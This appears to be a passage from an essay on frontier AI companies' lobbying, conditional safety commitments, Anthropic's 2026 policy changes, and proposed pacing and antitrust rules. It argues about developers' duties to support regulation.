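| Anthropic | Endorsed the final text | $40 million to a pro-safeguards nonprofit, plus personal gifts from its chief executive | Agreed to outside auditors |
| OpenAI | Asked for federal and European rules to count as compliance | At least $25 million from its president and his wife to Leading the Future | Agreed to outside auditors |
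| Google | Opposition through a trade association | Joint main funder of California Leads | Agreed to outside auditors |
| Meta | Opposition through a trade association | Joint main funder of California Leads | Agreed to outside auditors |

### Ratings and public comments

Ratings of AI companies include political conduct, but give it little weight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers. Its summer 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Engagement with proposed safety regulation was one of 33 indicators across six areas. If every indicator counted equally, a company that fought every safety bill would lose about 3% of its marks. In 2018, Lyon and colleagues found a similar gap in how social responsibility ratings treat political conduct.

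A separate grade for political conduct would make it harder for a company to hide lobbying behind good technical work. It would also make the choice of grader more important. The institute was a registered supporter of SB 53, so it is not neutral about which bills a responsible company should back. A rating agency could reduce the effect of its own views by publishing each company's position on each bill and letting readers apply their own standard, much as the table above does.

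Another way to judge companies is by the evidence they give to regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, individuals and others sent to ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. A typical business comment cited about four sources. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many, and universities and civil society groups more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

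The result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material in public comments. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence businesses cite. They suggest such calls may be a way to delay regulation, but this goes further than their data, which do not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule. Their business category also covers every kind of firm, not just frontier developers.

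Citations are also an imperfect measure of useful evidence. A heater company that sent an agency its own fire records might cite nothing and still provide what the agency most needed. An AI developer's unpublished test results could be equally valuable. When businesses cited their own organisation's research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, so an agency would need an independent way to check them.

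Trade associations cited laws at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which firms write less formal comments and their associations make the detailed legal case. If so, anyone who judges a company only by its own filings would miss much of the argument made on its behalf, as they would have missed Google's and Meta's part in opposing SB 53.

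## Whether the duty binds AI developers whose safety depends on their rivals

Developers tell agencies what they want from government, and their published safety frameworks describe what they are willing to do when no law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say in their frameworks that some of their measures depend on what other developers do. These are conditional safety commitments, which lapse or loosen if rivals do not match them. Baumol's manager could have made the same kind of commitment about his river, and a company that makes one faces the same question he did about what it owes to a law that would bind everyone.

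### What the frameworks make conditional

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer took them. It says the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

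Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective February 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all developers should do. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors. The table summarises them and adds a case that none of them covers. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

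| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can clearly make that argument about its own | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
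| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several developers are close together and at least one is careless | Nothing that requires a delay |

The case in the last row is the kind of race that most worries people who want regulation. Cooperation is also hard to start with conditional promises. If two developers each promise to be safe once the other is, both can keep their word while staying fast. A law avoids this by setting the same date for everyone.

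### The February 2026 change and the November statement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2026 version dropped that commitment. An update in April clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this gives rivals and the public much less assurance than a promise to do so.

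Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post published with the new policy. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the dangerous thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. The safeguards planned for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

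The policy makes a stronger claim, that a lone pause could leave the world less safe because the least careful developers would then set the pace. That depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 each, for a total of about 7. If the careful one pauses, the total falls to about 6. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, and the risk from each rises to 3.5, the total returns to about 7. The pause reduces the total only if the rivals' combined risk rises by less than 1 point, and it increases the total if their risk rises by more. A rule that brought all three developers down to 1 would cut the total to about 3.

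Green distrusted the defence that someone worse would do the job instead, so a developer that relies on it should publish its estimate of how rivals would respond.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the safety advocate Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, added that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

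The charge that Anthropic weakened its policy is fair, because the old version required a pause in circumstances where the new one does not. But the company did not do this "quietly", since it explained the change publicly on the day it took effect. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its word. The charges about lobbying are harder to assess together, because seeking rules that favour the company is a different wrong from weakening rules that bind it. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 are evidence for the second charge, although it gave public reasons for them.

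Twelve days later, Dario Amodei defended the company's approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. It does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He conceded that leading the field also accelerates it, and that the company had made many mistakes. His best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. That shows that companies copy each other's policies, but not that they would copy a pause that would hurt their business.

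### What a developer can afford alone

Competition excuses a developer only from measures it cannot sustain alone. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that there are fewer of these than the company's conditional promises imply.

| Measure | What Anthropic has done or said | What would make more possible |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons | Introduced alone in May 2025, at reasonable cost | Little, since it is already affordable |
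| Outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's | Committed to alone in September 2026 | A law requiring them at rival companies |
| A wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor | 14 days alone, but 60 to 90 days proposed for a law | A common rule |
| Security against the most capable state attackers | A RAND report calls its highest standard "currently not possible" | Technical progress and help from government |

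The security measure is an exception because it would remain impossible even if the rules bound every rival. A developer that blames competition for lacking such security is giving the wrong reason, and it should ask the government for help with security as well as for common rules.

The waiting period shows most clearly what a common rule could add. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports both figures and adds that Anthropic is delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, while a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for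 each would add 360 to 540.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps came nine months after the company said it could not commit to stricter measures alone. They do not contradict that statement, since a company can withstand a delay of several weeks but not an open-ended one. But they make it harder to believe that competition rules out any slowdown. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

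### Whether the plea creates a duty of support

The conditional argument set out earlier holds that a company which blames its rivals for its own conduct must help obtain a rule that would bind them. It starts from the company's admission that it would behave better if its rivals did too. Anthropic admits this openly in its policy, which lists measures that it recommends to everyone but will not promise to take alone. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions imply something similar. None of the three says that its present conduct is wrong. They would say it is the best available, but that defence also requires that no better alternative exist, and a law might provide one.

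The argument also requires that acting alone would unavoidably put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A long pause would do this, but weapons filters or outside evaluators would not. A leader can also avoid the disadvantage more easily than a struggling competitor can. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. Silver and Garofalo would excuse only what a company must do to avoid a net competitive disadvantage, and a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead before that happens.

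A common rule must also be able to remove the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions alone. An American law could do this among American developers, which compete for the same customers and researchers, but it would not bind developers in China. Helping to pass the law would take these companies little extra effort, since they already employ lobbyists and have the test results that legislators need.

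So the argument obliges frontier developers to support rules only on the safety measures they say competition from rivals keeps them from taking. Waiting for those rules does not excuse neglecting other safety measures.

Anthropic's policy contains a rule that resembles Heath's condition on the excuse. If the company judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other developers' systems would pose much of that risk anyway, its public risk report must describe what it did to encourage "appropriate regulatory action". If that reasoning played a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company must both approve the report. The rule is unusual in requiring the company to account for its political activity when it uses competition as a justification. But it only requires a description, so a report of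 one meeting with a senator would satisfy it, although readers could see how little the company had done.

Amodei has done more than that. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing of advanced models. His November essay outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Publishing an essay commits a company to less than endorsing a bill that legislators could pass. Anthropic will face a harder test when a bill contains most of what Amodei asked for and some things he did not.

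### A small industry that built its own race

Asking for a rule is itself a collective action problem, but the stakes in AI make it less serious. Suppose a common rule would be worth $2 billion to each of five equal developers. A $40 million campaign by one of them would pay for itself if it raised the chance of the rule passing by two percentage points. One of five leading developers could plausibly do that, particularly by saying that it could comply, which would make it harder for the others to claim that nobody can. That influence also means each developer's opposition does more damage than one heater company's would.

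A developer that expects to win the race will still not ask for the rule out of self-interest. If it values its chance of winning at more than $2 billion, the rule would cost it money, so only a duty could give it a reason to ask.

Whether a developer that helped to start the race owes more is a separate question. English criminal law allows a defence of duress to people who commit certain crimes under threat, but denies it to someone who voluntarily joined a violent gang and should have foreseen the threats. Frontier developers are not criminals, but like the gang member, they chose to enter a competition whose dangers they understood. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before he helped to found Anthropic. Several people at OpenAI published a detailed account of the racing problem in 2019, yet the company released ChatGPT three years later, and its competitors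 hurried to respond.

Amodei answers that others would have built the technology anyway, and that Anthropic's presence has made the whole industry safer. If so, the company has done less harm than its critics think, or even some good. Nobody can check this, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it. That doubt should count against the company that relies on the claim, at least when the extra duty is as light as giving evidence and endorsing a rule. A company that joined later and followed the leaders owes the same kind of support, but less of it.

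### Rules that favour the leaders

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports critics' complaint that both companies' proposals of September 2026 were partly meant to entrench them against smaller rivals. A rule can burden smaller rivals more heavily even if no one intends it to. If housing a team of evaluators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million.

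Legislators can exempt small developers, as California did, and Anthropic says in its own policy that regulators should try to spare them unnecessary burdens. The design of a speed limit also affects which companies benefit. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier mainly slows the leader and lets others catch up, whereas a limit on how fast every company may improve would keep the leader ahead. A developer can show good faith by supporting the version that disadvantages it more.

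Karpf's objection is different. He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but thinks the industry should not regulate itself, least of all under its current leader. This counts against letting Amodei set the pace, but not against his asking Congress to set it, provided legislators also hear from people with no stake in Anthropic's position.

### Rivals in other countries

The most common argument against a binding rule is that foreign developers would ignore it. On this view, China gains every month that American companies lose to regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that moving faster creates a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that the lead makes the country safer on balance.

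Abiri rejects all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, as environmental standards helped electric car makers. He also thinks that unregulated AI would give attackers better tools for cybercrime and biological weapons, which would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals.

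Abiri's evidence for the second assumption is better for some rules than for others. Studies of pollution standards give some reason to think that requirements to test models or report incidents would slow developers very little. But they tell us almost nothing about the effects of a speed limit, which is meant to slow developers. Fast copying can also weaken his argument, because it shortens leads. A country that is nine months ahead and waits three months is still six months ahead, but one that is only two months ahead falls behind. Abiri would reply that such a short lead was worth little anyway. That reply is less convincing if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since a lead of a few weeks might then grow.

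Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, but he still wants to slow down. To do both, he would keep export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. A developer that shares his fear could ask for a limit on the pace of AI development, which the government could suspend if a foreign competitor came too close to catching up. The race argument is not a good reason to oppose audits, evaluators or weapons filters, because they take little time.

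Companies that use the argument should also show how many weeks they estimate a particular requirement would delay them and explain why those weeks matter, because developers gain commercially from lighter regulation whether or not it makes the country safer. Abiri notes that OpenAI and Google both invoked international competition in advice to the White House in March 2025.

### Certification by private bodies

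A developer might believe that private oversight would work better than a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The paper argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that rules should apply to companies rather than to models because the definition of a frontier model keeps changing. Certifying bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who may break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

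Developers would still have to engage in politics under this private governance scheme, because it needs a statute. A company that prefers the scheme to SB 53 should ask legislators to pass that statute. If the company praises private governance only when a public rule is close to adoption, it is using the idea to delay regulation.

Certification would also be voluntary, so it might miss the developers that most need it. If a developer expects to lose $200 million in lawsuits over misuse, it gains by paying $50 million for certification that shields it from them. If it expects to lose only $20 million, perhaps because victims could not prove which model an attacker had used, it gains by not certifying. Its rivals would then face the same competition as before. The California congressman Sam Liccardo has proposed a related bill, under which a federal centre would identify the industry's best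 safety practices and shield developers that meet them from liability under state law. That standard would rise as companies improved, but a small group of developers could keep it low if they all improved slowly.

### Asking for a law together and slowing down together

Developers sometimes say that antitrust law prevents them from cooperating on safety. It is a good reason not to agree privately to slow down, but a poor reason to stay politically silent, because American law treats private agreements between competitors very differently from political advocacy.

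Competitors may generally petition the government together. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that railway companies had not violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, by jointly campaigning against the trucking industry and persuading Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Court reached this conclusion even though the railways wanted to harm their competitors and had disguised some of the campaign as the work of independent groups. The protection excludes sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a rival. Five developers could therefore sign a letter asking Congress to impose a speed limit on all of them. The law would even let them do it through a front group, though Ron and Singer would condemn that.

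A private agreement to delay new models is much riskier, whatever its motive. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The justices held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an association could not justify its agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous.

The issue became practical in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some forms of coordination "will require government support", and he wanted an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators and would not wait for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

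Within a week, four subscribers had sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting.

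Plaintiffs in antitrust conspiracy cases must show an agreement, and similar conduct is not enough by itself. Several executives who separately tell Congress that AI should slow down have not obviously agreed on anything. An executive who tells a rival "we will slow down if you do" comes closer to an agreement, and conditional safety commitments can resemble that offer. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by asking for a law than by publicly making its safety commitments conditional on what its competitors do. Steps that each company takes alone, such as giving evaluators access, need no agreement.

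Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored arrangements. The 1978 ruling makes that doubtful for an agreement to delay new models. But a broad exemption would let a few companies decide how fast AI develops, and they could use the same meetings to divide customers or hold back cheaper products. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, which carries much less of that risk.

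A waiver also leaves each company free to refuse or withdraw, so it would not bind a careless rival. If Amodei is right that the industry must slow down together, a law is the better remedy, and his company's lawyers have no reason to stop him from asking for one.

### A developer facing a bill

Suppose the next Congress considers a bill covering every AI developer that sells in the United States and earns more than $500 million a year. The bill would require each developer to admit outside evaluators and to wait 60 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The positions examined so far imply different duties for a developer that expects to lose money under this bill.

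| Position | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Friedman's shareholder argument | Oppose the bill, within the law and without deception |
| Bowie's 2013 rule | Do not fight the bill to keep profits that come from exposing others to risk, but feel free to ask that it cover every competitor |
| Heath's original rule | Do not try to defeat, weaken or delay the bill, directly or through an association |
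| Heath's condition on the excuse | Work for this bill or an equally effective one, or stop blaming rivals |
| Rawls's duty to further just arrangements | Give legislators evidence and an endorsement, since both are cheap |
| Ron and Singer's democratic theory | Say everything in public, and do not use dominant power or hidden money on either side |
| A duty to act alone | Admit the evaluators and start waiting 60 days now |

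All of these except Friedman's shareholder argument and the duty to act alone depend on the bill being justified, and a developer may sincerely think it isn't. Legislators can test this against the developer's own framework. Anthropic has published a list of what it thinks every frontier developer should do, so it could hardly oppose a bill that required the same things without explaining why its recommendations were wrong. It could still object to a badly drafted definition or an impossible deadline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less that legislators could compare with a bill, but each has named safeguards it considers necessary for dangerous models.

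The most likely dispute is over the length of the 60-day waiting period. A developer might accept the evaluators but believe that 30 days would give them enough time to find problems. Under Heath's original rule, it may present its evidence for 30 days, as long as it does not try to stop the bill if legislators keep the longer period. If it has blamed its rivals for moving too fast, it should also tell the committee publicly that it wants a waiting period, publish the test results behind its preference for 30 days, and say whether it would rather have the bill with 60 days than no bill at all.
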